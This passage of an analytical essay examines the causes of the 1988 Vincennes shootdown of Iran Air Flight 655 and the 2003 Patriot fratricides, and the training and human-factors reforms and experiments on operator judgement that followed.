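Fogarty's team suggested how a climbing aircraft could have been mistaken for a descending one. Once the aircraft was within 15 nautical miles, the tactical information coordinator, who was passing track data over the circuit, may have read out only the range, and listeners may have taken it for the altitude. On the tapes, the airliner was at 12,000 feet when it was 14 miles away and at 12,950 feet when it was 10 miles away. Anyone who heard "fourteen, twelve, ten" as thousands of feet would have thought it was descending. The coordinator may also have confused the two figures on his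 own readout. The team recommended a redesign to show altitude directly on the large screens, where Rogers could have checked it himself.

### The track-number hypothesis

Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), gives a different explanation. She took its main steps from interviews with Rogers, who also checked her account of them.

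Ships that share tracks over Link 11 each draw track numbers from an assigned block. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576, and it gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft at almost the same time and reported it as 4130, then as 4131 after briefly dropping off the link. Both numbers were outside the Sides' assigned block. Aegis matched the two ships' reports as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert the operators to the change.

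Meanwhile, more than 100 nautical miles away in the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance happened to give the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending and accelerating. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the Vincennes's link and brought the Spruance's track with it. Rogers recalled asking "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away and he was close to a decision. In his account, an operator typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen. He was told that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and descending, with a speed of 459 knots.

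The best evidence for this is a single entry on the Vincennes's tapes. At 10:22 someone at a fire-control console hooked track 4474 for five seconds. The track was 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was then 20 to 25 miles to the north-east, at between 8,400 and 10,000 feet and about 360 knots. So the old number was back in the ship's system, attached to another aircraft, at about the time Rogers says he asked about it. Two operators also recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed attacker. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots on the tapes, and confusing range with altitude would not explain the higher speeds.

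The statistical part of the thesis is much weaker. Dotterway collected 18 altitudes that 12 crew members remembered. They trended only loosely downward over time, with a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line descent. She then removed nine: seven that were close to the tapes and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.84, which she took as evidence that operators had been watching a second aircraft. But removing the recollections that matched a climbing aircraft was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The tape data she had also contained only one position for the A-6, so most of its supposed flight path came from the testimony it was meant to explain.

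The recalled ranges also fit the hypothesis poorly. An operator who called up track 4474 would have seen a distance of about 110 miles beside the altitude, yet none of the nine remaining recollections gave a range of more than 25 miles. The hypothesis is still possible if one person read out only the A-6's altitude and speed, and colleagues took these figures to be for the aircraft they were already following. Even then, most of the low altitudes come from the last minute and lie between 5,500 and 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team had another explanation for one of these memories, a supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet at six miles. The airliner was falling through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Four of Dotterway's nine recollections are of 7,700 or 7,800 feet, so some of these may also be memories of the falling aircraft.

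The tactical information coordinator remembered the track number changing from 4474 to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. Fogarty's team thought his reports of a descent had influenced the others most. If his memory was right, he knew the new number, but nobody has established whether he told the others.

The Department of Defense inquiry found that no track crossover had occurred, meaning that the system had not attached one object's data to another object's track. This is evidence against any account in which Aegis itself swapped the Airbus and the A-6. Dotterway likewise notes that the computer's internal storage number for the airliner stayed the same from detection to impact. Her hypothesis is consistent with the inquiry's finding, because a person could have asked for a track number that now belonged to something else without any crossover taking place.

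The evidence shows that 4474 was in use for a distant aircraft and that one operator looked at it, but not that this operator answered Rogers or that anyone gave him the A-6's data. Nobody recorded the headset circuit, and the inquiry's report contains no statement by the person at the fire-control console about what he saw. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew's judgement. The tapes recorded the operators' button actions and could still provide more evidence. A full list of every time someone called up 4474 would be a much better test than comparing people's memories. In the thesis, Dotterway considered the case for a second aircraft very strong, but *The Vincennes incident*, the article she later wrote with her adviser Nancy Roberts, presents the transposed numbers as "one possible explanation".

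If the hypothesis is correct, the operator who looked up 4474 received accurate data on the wrong aircraft and believed it, as did everyone who heard him. That would be misplaced reliance, as in the Patriot cases, and the usual description of the Vincennes crew as rejecting the machine's output would be wrong on an important point. If listeners instead mistook range for altitude, they would also have thought they were following the system, which leaves little room for a deliberate override. Only scenario fulfillment fits the idea of a crew that had the right figures and disregarded them, and even on that theory the operator did so unconsciously.

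But the descent was only one of several reasons for firing. An operator had already associated the aircraft with a military IFF code, and the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian air force used and did not answer warnings. Rogers described the track number as one piece of the puzzle. Captain David Carlson of the Sides had been following the same aircraft, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports his view that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Carlson was not under apparent attack, and the Sides had issued the number 4131, so the change from 4474 could not have misled his crew in the same way.

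### Failed controls in the Tornado shootdown

The most systematic study of causes above the level of the Patriot operators is by McCarthy, who applied a method called CAST to the loss of the Tornado. CAST is based on an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who supervised his thesis. In her model, safety depends on controllers, which can be people, organisations or machines. Each needs a safety goal, a way of acting, feedback, and a model of the process it controls. Accidents usually happen when this process model no longer matches the real process. The analyst starts with the physical events and moves up the chain of command, asking at each level which control failed and why the people there thought they were acting sensibly.

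McCarthy began with three hazards: a friendly aircraft within range of a missile battery, a failure to identify it as friendly, and an engagement. Nobody could remove the first, because aircraft and batteries had to operate in the same area, so the controls had to prevent the other two.

| Level | Controls that failed | What people there believed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode I codes, no data link, and very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They were firing in self-defence, and Mode IV would reveal a friendly aircraft |
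| Battalion headquarters | No instruction to narrow the criteria, no second means of identification for the battery, and too little training in judging targets | Possibly that IFF would be enough |
| Tornado crew and their air wing | A ground test of Mode IV only, no confirmed reply in flight, and no cockpit warning of the fault | The aircraft's IFF was working |
| Land and air commands | No full air picture for the battery, and return procedures that ignored the position of Patriot units | Not stated |
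| Combined headquarters in Qatar | Weak policies on testing IFF, separating aircraft from batteries and tightening the criteria | The ground test of IFF was enough |

The most useful addition to the British board's findings concerns the battalion's role. To protect troops at Camp Doha, commanders had deliberately put the battery into operation without its communications equipment. McCarthy accepts that the voice relay was too slow for a question about one fast-moving target. But he says the battalion could have used it earlier to send standing instructions, and the crew could then have entered narrower criteria by hand. He also points out that the land and air commands had liaison staff at each other's headquarters, but their work did not stop returning aircraft from flying near the battery.

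McCarthy worked mainly from the published British and American summaries and had no new testimony. He makes clear that his account of what the battalion believed is a guess. The failure to check the Tornado's replies in flight is also uncertain, because the British summary does not explain why the RAF Regiment unit logged no fault.

He finds failed controls at every operational level, but his hierarchy stops at the headquarters in Qatar and has no level for Raytheon, the Army's procurement staff or the people who wrote the classification software. He does not examine who chose the broad criteria, why a missing IFF reply counted as evidence of a missile, or what happened to the results of earlier tests. He could have extended CAST to those decisions.

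The CAST analysis helps explain why the crew accepted the label, but it does not change the fact that they accepted a wrong one. It also allows a comparison with the Vincennes that does not depend on whether people trusted the machine. Dotterway concluded that the ship lacked negative feedback, meaning information that would have exposed an error in time for someone to correct it. McCarthy's battery lacked it too. In both cases, people had a false belief about an aircraft and no effective check on it. This similarity is real but very general, since Leveson's model describes most accidents in these terms. It does not explain why one crew's false belief differed from the system's data while the other crew's came from the system's own label.

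### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Some writers have treated the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in the 1980s for accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Tight coupling requires central control and quick, fixed responses, whereas complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening. An organisation cannot fully provide both, and Perrow argued that such systems will sooner or later have serious accidents.

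The reuse of track number 4474 looks like a clear example of minor events combining in a way that was hard to foresee. Small actions by three ships and an automatic matching program may together have given a distant aircraft's data to a captain who had a few minutes to decide. The F/A-18 shootdown is similar, as false tracks from several radars seemed to confirm one another and an order to make launchers ready led to a launch. The Tornado shootdown fits this pattern less well, because its main causes were an IFF fault and overly broad criteria, neither of which was hard to foresee.

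A rival school studies aircraft carriers and other dangerous workplaces with good safety records, which it calls high reliability organisations. It attributes those records to experienced staff, respect for expertise over rank, and a habit of learning from small failures. On this view, better training and organisation could have prevented the shootdowns.

### Ding's argument about procurement

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools examine what armed forces do with a system once they have it, while many of the decisions that matter for safety are made earlier. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions at the concept stage.

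Ding's explanation concerns the "waterfall" method of writing software, in which a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Operators mostly see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects three results: displays that are hard to use, hazards that nobody discovers because the developers do not know how crews will work, and known faults that remain because it is too late to redesign. A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the second result. A timing error that grew the longer the computer ran helped an Iraqi Scud get through and kill 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

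For the Vincennes, Ding relies mainly on Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the mid-1970s he urged RCA to show operators how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it, but RCA did not include the indicator. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours. Ding supports this with a General Accounting Office report that came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews completed before it. The report listed many limits on the testing of Aegis, including the use of a land site that could not fire missiles. In tests at sea, crews could often work out when a mock attack was coming and from which direction.

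Ding traces the Patriot problem back to at least 1985, when Raytheon received a contract to modernise the software. He relies heavily on Hawley, who recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface because the money had already been spent. The strongest evidence concerns the Tornado. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

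Ding uses known faults like this one to argue against normal accident theory. If testers had already seen the misclassification, it was not an unforeseeable interaction. Similarly, he argues that if the Vincennes crew did confuse track numbers, the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing a number automatically and at least provided an alert. He concedes that the false tracks in the F/A-18 case fit the theory better, because they would have been hard to discover during development. Ding concedes too much in one respect, because on Riggs's evidence soldiers and Raytheon staff knew of false tracks before the invasion. But they did not know the cause, and a fault that experts can see but not understand is close to what Perrow had in mind.

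Ding argues, against the theory of reliable organisations, that more experienced crews would not have made much difference. The Patriot crews had too little time and information to correct the system's classifications, and sailors who found a fault in Aegis during training could not have redesigned it. His argument is strong where information was missing, but less convincing for the F/A-18 if Alpha Battery did spare the second aircraft, as Riggs's sources claimed, while using the same software as Echo Battery.

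The procurement argument has other weaknesses. The waterfall method was the normal way of writing military software, so it also produced the software used in Patriot's nine successful engagements and on the Aegis ships that never shot down an airliner. It can explain why a hazard existed, but not why an accident happened on a particular day. Ding's only example of the opposite method is the planning software that the US Air Force used for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single operation, and that a software failure would have been less dangerous.

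Missing feedback does not fully explain the lack of an altitude indicator either. A former operator on RCA's staff explained what crews needed, but his superiors overruled him. More meetings with the Navy might have strengthened his position, but managers could have ignored those too. The indicator also might not have saved Flight 655. An arrow beside the airliner's symbol on a large screen would have shown Rogers that the plane was climbing. But an indicator in a readout that an operator called up by typing 4474 would have shown the A-6 descending, making the false report more persuasive. The two best-known criticisms of the Aegis displays therefore call for different remedies, and an indicator alone would not have provided both.

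Ding says that the system's handling of IFF was central in the Patriot case. Closer contact between the Army and Raytheon might have changed the rule that treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile, but it would not have repaired the fault in the Tornado's own IFF.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues attribute the two mistakes to the Navy and the Army using very similar machines in opposite ways. The Navy assigned several qualified people to identify a track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. The Army relied on automatic engagement and rote drills, and Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it. On this account, the mistakes really were opposite, and each service made its own mistake more likely.

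The study's comparison of the Navy and the Army cannot separate the effect of doctrine from the effects of the systems' output and the threats they were meant to counter. Aegis gave its crew measurements, while Patriot gave its crews a conclusion. The Army also preferred automatic engagement in large part because ballistic missiles are so fast. In addition, the study has only one Navy shootdown to compare.

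The study's evidence about the Navy is also thin. The training manual it quotes on distrust of IFF equipment dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot have shaped the crew's training. The manual may record an older attitude, but the study does not show this. Fogarty's findings, as Dotterway summarises them, are better evidence of an organisational cause. During operations in the Gulf, a different officer took over the coordination of air defence on the Vincennes, and the officer who normally did it worked largely as a console operator. The replacement was responsible for the air defence of both the ship and the wider force, and also had to relay reports by radio. Fogarty thought this load had reduced the replacement's ability to judge the airliner's flight path and identity for himself.

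This arrangement gave people the decisive role, as Kahn and colleagues say the Navy preferred, but it did not give the responsible officer time to use the data. A general preference for human judgement therefore explains the error poorly. If one officer had been free to watch the altitude, the same sailors might have reached a different conclusion without trusting Aegis any more than they did.

### Where the explanations conflict

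Ding disagrees most directly with Kahn and colleagues about training. Ding holds that operators inherited faults that training could not remove, while Kahn and colleagues hold that doctrine and training taught operators how far to trust the system. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles offer a way to test the two views. Ding suggests that closer work with users could have produced software that adapted to the threats in a particular region. But if McCarthy is right that the crew could have typed in narrower criteria, the software already had some of this flexibility, and the immediate failure lay with a headquarters that did not order the crew to use it. McCarthy gives no source for the claim that the crew could have narrowed the criteria, and it needs more checking than it has received.

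The history of the fault nevertheless supports part of Ding's case. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army and Raytheon could have changed the software, and the Army could have taught crews about the danger. Either could have been done without the other, but the crew that fired at the Tornado had neither the corrected software nor the training. Procurement explains why the fault was still present in Kuwait, while the crew did not suspect it because they had not been taught about it.

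The organisational explanation is stronger for the F/A-18. A better interface might have warned the tactical director what his order would do in automatic mode, but the Army had chosen that mode and could have required a person's consent without rewriting the software. The missing altitude display on the Vincennes is a well-documented design weakness, but the broader claim that the waterfall method caused it rests largely on Jaffe's memory.

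The explanations also differ in whether they preserve the contrast between the two cases. Kahn and colleagues' explanation depends on the errors being opposite, because it attributes them to opposite doctrines. Ding traces both errors to a common origin, but his account still has to allow for different results, since Aegis made correct information hard to use while Patriot made it hard to question a wrong conclusion. The contrast would disappear only if the Vincennes crew misheard a range or looked up the wrong aircraft, because they would then have believed they were acting on information from Aegis. The evidence for either mistake is incomplete, but the evidence that the crew knowingly rejected a correct altitude is no better.

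## Field studies of crews and the reforms after each case

After each shootdown, the service involved paid for research into how its crews learn and make decisions. The Navy's research began more than a decade before the Patriot losses, but there is little sign that the people responsible for Patriot used it.

### The Navy after 1988

Fogarty's team recommended that ships with equipment like the Vincennes's show altitude on their large screens. It wanted the IFF range gate to follow whichever track an operator had selected, so that the operator would be less likely to pick up another aircraft's reply. These changes would have helped even badly frightened operators, because each removed an opportunity for error. The team also called for training amid civil air traffic and for research into how stress affects crews, because it believed stress had distorted what people saw.

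The Navy funded a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), on how teams in a combat information center make decisions when time is short and the information is ambiguous. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) summarise what the Navy concluded after more than ten years of work. Good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is nearby, what it signifies and what it will do next. Operators need deep technical and tactical knowledge to achieve it. Aegis operators must also learn to adapt when events do not match a drill, and ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

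The Navy's researchers also developed a method for writing exercises, which *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) later recommended to the Army. Trainers list the skills a job requires, script events that force trainees to use them, and decide beforehand what counts as good performance. Afterwards, they explain to the trainees why each decision was right or wrong. In an exercise based on the Vincennes, for example, an airliner could climb along an air route while the ship fights gunboats and one crew member insists the airliner is a fighter. The debriefing would then cover who had checked the airliner's altitude.

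Hawley and Mares cited the Navy's conclusions to support similar reforms in the Army. The conclusions are plausible, but they do not measure whether Aegis crews became better at telling airliners from fighters. A research programme on decision-making also does not show whether ships received the new altitude display and IFF gate.

The Army could have learned from the Vincennes shootdown before 2003. Hawley and his colleagues reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments and test reports on Patriot and found no mention of it, although specialists had discussed the case widely. The assessors kept concentrating on controls, displays and symbols even as the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. When tests exposed problems with human performance, officials often dismissed them as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, but most went unfixed.

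### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence base at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make Patriot operators vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the laboratory's response, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Over the summer and autumn, his team watched crews train and operate the system to add to the evidence from inquiry papers and interviews.

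Vane already thought that operators lacked vigilance, did not take in what their screens showed and trusted the automation completely. Hawley largely agreed with this description but put most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The project was a case study of two accidents whose outcomes the team already knew, and it had no comparison group of crews with different training. Such a study can explain how design and training might have produced an error, but not how often they would produce one.

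Hawley's explanation did not depend entirely on hindsight, because he had written an unpublished paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992. A warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. An expanded version was published as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), the first of three reports from the project on automation, design and training. Hawley thinks specialists can predict the kinds of error that a badly automated system will produce, but not when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

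### Undisciplined automation

Hawley's chain of causes begins with "undisciplined automation". In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he explains that designers automate every function they can and leave operators to monitor the result and override it when it is wrong. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers paid little explicit attention to what these remaining tasks were, whether people could perform them, how to train people for them, or how the tasks affected the reliability of the whole system, including its crew.

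An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistaken shots. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the traffic was denser and harder to tell apart. Hawley says Patriot had the automatic mode because the logic was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use the mode. It changed its view after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot units used the mode against Iraqi Scuds.

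Hawley accepts that crews facing a mass attack by ballistic missiles need a highly automated system, and that operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. But he criticises the Army for using a mode designed for one setting in another without working out what the crew would have to do differently.

### Monitoring and rote drills

Operators in this position face what Hawley and colleagues, following other researchers, call the Catch-22 of supervisory control. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine can do it better than a person, then leave a person to notice the machine's mistakes. The better the machine performs, the harder it is to notice them. For example, an operator who has checked 500 classifications and found them all correct has learned to see checking as a waste of effort, and still hasn't seen what an error looks like.

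Automation also makes it harder to learn to intervene. In a manual system, trainees can begin with simple tasks and move on to difficult ones. An automated system may do the whole task, so trainees watch it without learning how to weigh the evidence. When something goes wrong, people who have been out of the control loop take longer to notice and to work out what is happening.

Patriot training made these problems worse. Hawley and colleagues found that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and move their equipment, as a fixed sequence of steps. A trainee could pass every step and still understand little of the battle as a whole. After seeing an exercise about three times, trainees also began to recognise it and play to its script. If every missile symbol in a drill stands for a real missile, the crew that fires fastest will also be the most accurate,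 and a crew that stops to check only loses time. Such drills teach trainees to approve quickly without thinking, even if no instructor tells them to.

The team also thought that crews qualified too soon. By its estimates, a US officer could become a tactical control officer after about eight months, including as little as four months of on-the-job training. An enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant after about nine months, but maintenance took up more than half of the initial 19-week course. The Israeli equivalent of a tactical control officer needed at least 31 months of training and service in a unit, and was automatically removed from alert duty after failing an examination. US air-traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

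Both the Israelis and the air-traffic authorities expected people to spend more than three times as long as US crews preparing for comparable work. These comparisons do not prove that longer training prevents mistaken engagements. The US figures came from conversations with experienced staff, the Israeli total included time in junior posts, and the team did not compare the groups' error rates. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organisation had found the right length of training.

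In 2017 Hawley argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If operators approve whatever the system recommends, consent mode and veto mode lead to the same engagements, except that consent mode may be slower. This describes the Tornado shootdown fairly well. The crew had to launch the missile themselves, but had little training in recognising a false classification. The claim is too strong as a general rule. If Riggs's sources were right about Alpha Battery, officers who had come through the same training system examined a false missile track and held their fire. In 2011 Hawley had written more cautiously that poor training combined with extensive automation "can result in" a fully automated system.

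### What the Army changed

In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink Patriot's automation, its operators' roles and its chain of command so that soldiers made the firing decisions. It also recommended developing more expert crews and command teams. The team wrote of expertise rather than training because it wanted operators who could reason about an unfamiliar situation. The Defense Science Board likewise called for exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warned that if the Army simply added the events of 2003 to the exercises, crews would learn them as another routine. Operators needed to learn when the software was unreliable, so that they neither trusted nor doubted everything it showed.

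The most drastic change had already come during the war, when the Air Force responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile could arrive before a unit received permission to fire. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot could have engaged, so the rule went untested in that campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

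The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Armed Forces Journal describes as a step back from fully automated engagement. It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers at standby. When Weapon Safe is on, an operator has to consent to each engagement, so an order to make the launchers ready should no longer fire a missile by itself. This addresses the probable cause of the F/A-18 launch, but it protects much less against a repeat of the Tornado shootdown, in which the crew chose to fire because they believed the classification.

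The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion's command post that would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the control stations. Hawley compared it to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. More people with a wider view of the airspace might have recognised the Tornado as a returning aircraft. The Vincennes had such a center, but its crew still passed false reports to the captain. A larger team helps only if its members check one another's information, and the Army would have to show that the team could decide quickly enough.

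In 2006 the Army tested the new command post and a major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, designed to correct many of the faults seen in 2003. Hawley's team took part as human-factors evaluators. In the months before the test, they saw the test unit complete its scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, and the computers still dropped tracks or matched them wrongly. Test staff rewrote some events to allow for the crews' weaknesses.

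The results count against the reforms but do not show which one failed. Poorly prepared crews might have done badly even with good software, and better preparation might have helped them cope with the faults in this software. Hawley wrote that no later analysis could rescue a test whose participants were not ready for it. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. Even so, the request to release the software barely addressed the human-performance problems.

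Hawley found an administrative reason why such problems lasted. If a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and the independent evaluator monitored progress. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. The Army could therefore identify a weakness in its training without any procedure requiring someone to correct it, which supports the view that the problem was partly organisational.

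### How Hawley judged the results

Hawley's team spent five years helping the Army carry out some of the team's recommendations. It and the Air Defense School demonstrated a different kind of training, in which experienced operators used separate simulators to teach soldiers from a working Patriot unit. The soldiers practised specific skills under close supervision and received detailed feedback. Armed Forces Journal describes the results as positive, and Patriot units were later able to acquire the extra equipment. But there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

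The team had helped design the demonstration it was judging, and Hawley describes no comparison group, so the positive results are weak evidence that this method works better than ordinary training. His reports on what the Army failed to do are more credible, partly because they reflect badly on a programme he had advised and partly because others agreed. J. Michael Gilmore, the Defense Department's director of operational testing, found after a later Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

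By 2017 Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question a classification. But it had not made training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistaken engagement still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

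Hawley had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. He no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. If even a well-trained crew cannot reliably supervise Patriot, developing better crews, as he recommended, can reduce the danger but not remove it, and more depends on whether and when commanders use the automatic mode. Hawley still argued for a high level of expertise, along with gradually earned trust and changes in how the Defense Department develops systems.

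Combat provided little evidence of whether the reforms worked. US Patriots did not fire again in the 2003 campaign, and a few later successes would not have been enough to show that the risk had fallen. If two in every 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft and each engagement were independent, an unreformed force would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing five engagements without such a mistake. That chance would fall below 5 per cent only after 15 engagements. The calculation also assumes a similar mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, since an attack with no friendly aircraft nearby would reveal very little about the risk of fratricide.

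### What Patriot soldiers said

A later study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), gives a different view of the crews' main weakness. The Army funded the work, but Hawley was not one of the researchers. They interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and observed nine training sessions and debriefings. They also asked each soldier to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful.

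| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Inability to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and ignoring the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing and will do next | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
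| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| One operator managing both the system's settings and its fire control | 2.8 |

Automation bias, which Hawley had placed at the centre of the 2003 shootdowns, ranked seventh. The reforms may have worked, so that soldiers no longer trusted the system blindly. Another possible explanation is that people who trust a system too much are unlikely to see this as a problem. The warrant officers who specialised in Patriot's technical operation were more worried about automation bias than other soldiers, which fits the second explanation, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The ranking also reflects soldiers' opinions about possible harm and does not measure how often they accepted a wrong classification.

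Hawley and the soldiers may differ less than the ranking suggests. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not know about the classification fault, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case probably misunderstood his own order. Both were failures to understand the system, the problem that soldiers ranked highest. Operators who do not know when the software is likely to be wrong have no reason to check one classification more carefully than another, so to an investigator they may look as if they simply trusted the machine too much.

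## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

An inquiry studies one accident whose outcome everyone already knows. In an experiment, researchers can show the same track to many people, change one condition at a time and compare each answer with the truth. They can also count both kinds of mistake: accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose 90 of a machine's 100 recommendations are right. An operator who accepts them all makes ten mistakes. If a warning about the machine's faults leads the operator to reject five of the wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones, wrong acceptances fall to five, but total mistakes rise to 25.

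Psychologists therefore distinguish sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell good advice from bad or an enemy from a friend, and response bias is how readily the person says yes. Changing only the response bias reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, people have to become better at telling the cases apart.

### The order of information

Some of the experiments most relevant to the Patriot accidents took place years before them. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) describes tests on Patriot officers in the simulators at Fort Bliss. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified the aircraft differently and made different decisions about whether to fire.

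A model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn shows how this can happen. People start with a belief and adjust it as each new item arrives. The stronger the belief, the more unfavourable evidence lowers it and the less favourable evidence raises it. Suppose an officer is 50 per cent sure that an aircraft is friendly, and each item moves the belief 40 per cent of the way towards 100 or zero. Favourable evidence raises it to 70, and unfavourable evidence then cuts it to 42. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 30 and then rises to 58. The later item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, both orders would give the same answer as long as each item means the same whenever it arrives.

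In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman reports that Patriot officers favoured their first impression (a primacy effect) when they could explain new information away, and gave more weight to the latest information when they could not. This happened with both individuals and two-person teams, so having a second person at the console did not prevent it.

In *Information Order and Outcome Framing*, Bruce Perrin and colleagues (2001) tested experienced active-duty US Navy officers in a simulation of a ship's defensive systems. The order in which the officers received information also significantly changed their judgements, while a heavier workload had only a minor effect. Some researchers regard such results as expert pattern matching, because order can carry real information. For example, an aircraft's turn towards a ship may mean something different after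 a warning than before one. Perrin's team thought its results were consistent with a bias, but accepted that pattern matching could also explain them.

These findings suggest how the Vincennes crew could have discounted correct altitudes. The "F-14" label came early, and a fighter can climb as well as an airliner, so the crew could easily reconcile the climb with the label. But Adelman's account can fit almost any outcome unless someone specifies in advance which evidence people can explain away.

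Training can remove the recency effect, at least in a simple task. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) had 140 undergraduates act as the commanding officer of a warship. For each aircraft, the students learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it had given a friendly reply to a warning. Before seeing any evidence, and again after each item, they rated the chance that the aircraft was friendly. They then completed four training blocks of 36 aircraft, where they could find out each aircraft's true identity.

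When the two items of evidence conflicted, they cancelled out, so the correct answer was the share of friendly aircraft in the training set. Before training, students gave an average final rating of 41.9 when the unfavourable item came last and 50.8 when the favourable one did. By the end of the third block, this difference had disappeared in all three groups, which trained on different mixes of aircraft. The ratings students gave before seeing any evidence also moved towards the share of friendly aircraft in their own training set.

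| Friendly to hostile aircraft in training | True percentage friendly | Mean initial rating after first block | Mean initial rating after fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| 3:1 | 75 | 56.7 | 68.6 |
| 1:3 | 25 | 47.8 | 40.2 |

After 144 aircraft, the students who had trained mostly on enemies still overestimated the share of friends by 15 percentage points. They had learned that enemies were more common faster than they learned how much more common. In two of the groups, students also reacted significantly less to new evidence as training went on. Wang and colleagues think these students had overreacted at first and corrected this as they grew more confident. Such confidence could be dangerous in air defence, because a crew that trains mostly on real missiles may become confident for reasons that do not apply when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

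Officers in the Patriot and Navy experiments had far more experience than these students, yet the order of the evidence still affected them. One likely reason is that the students could learn the identity of every aircraft, while crews in service seldom find out what an unidentified track was. The officers' tasks were also much richer, which gave them more scope to explain evidence away.

### The Navy's redesigned displays

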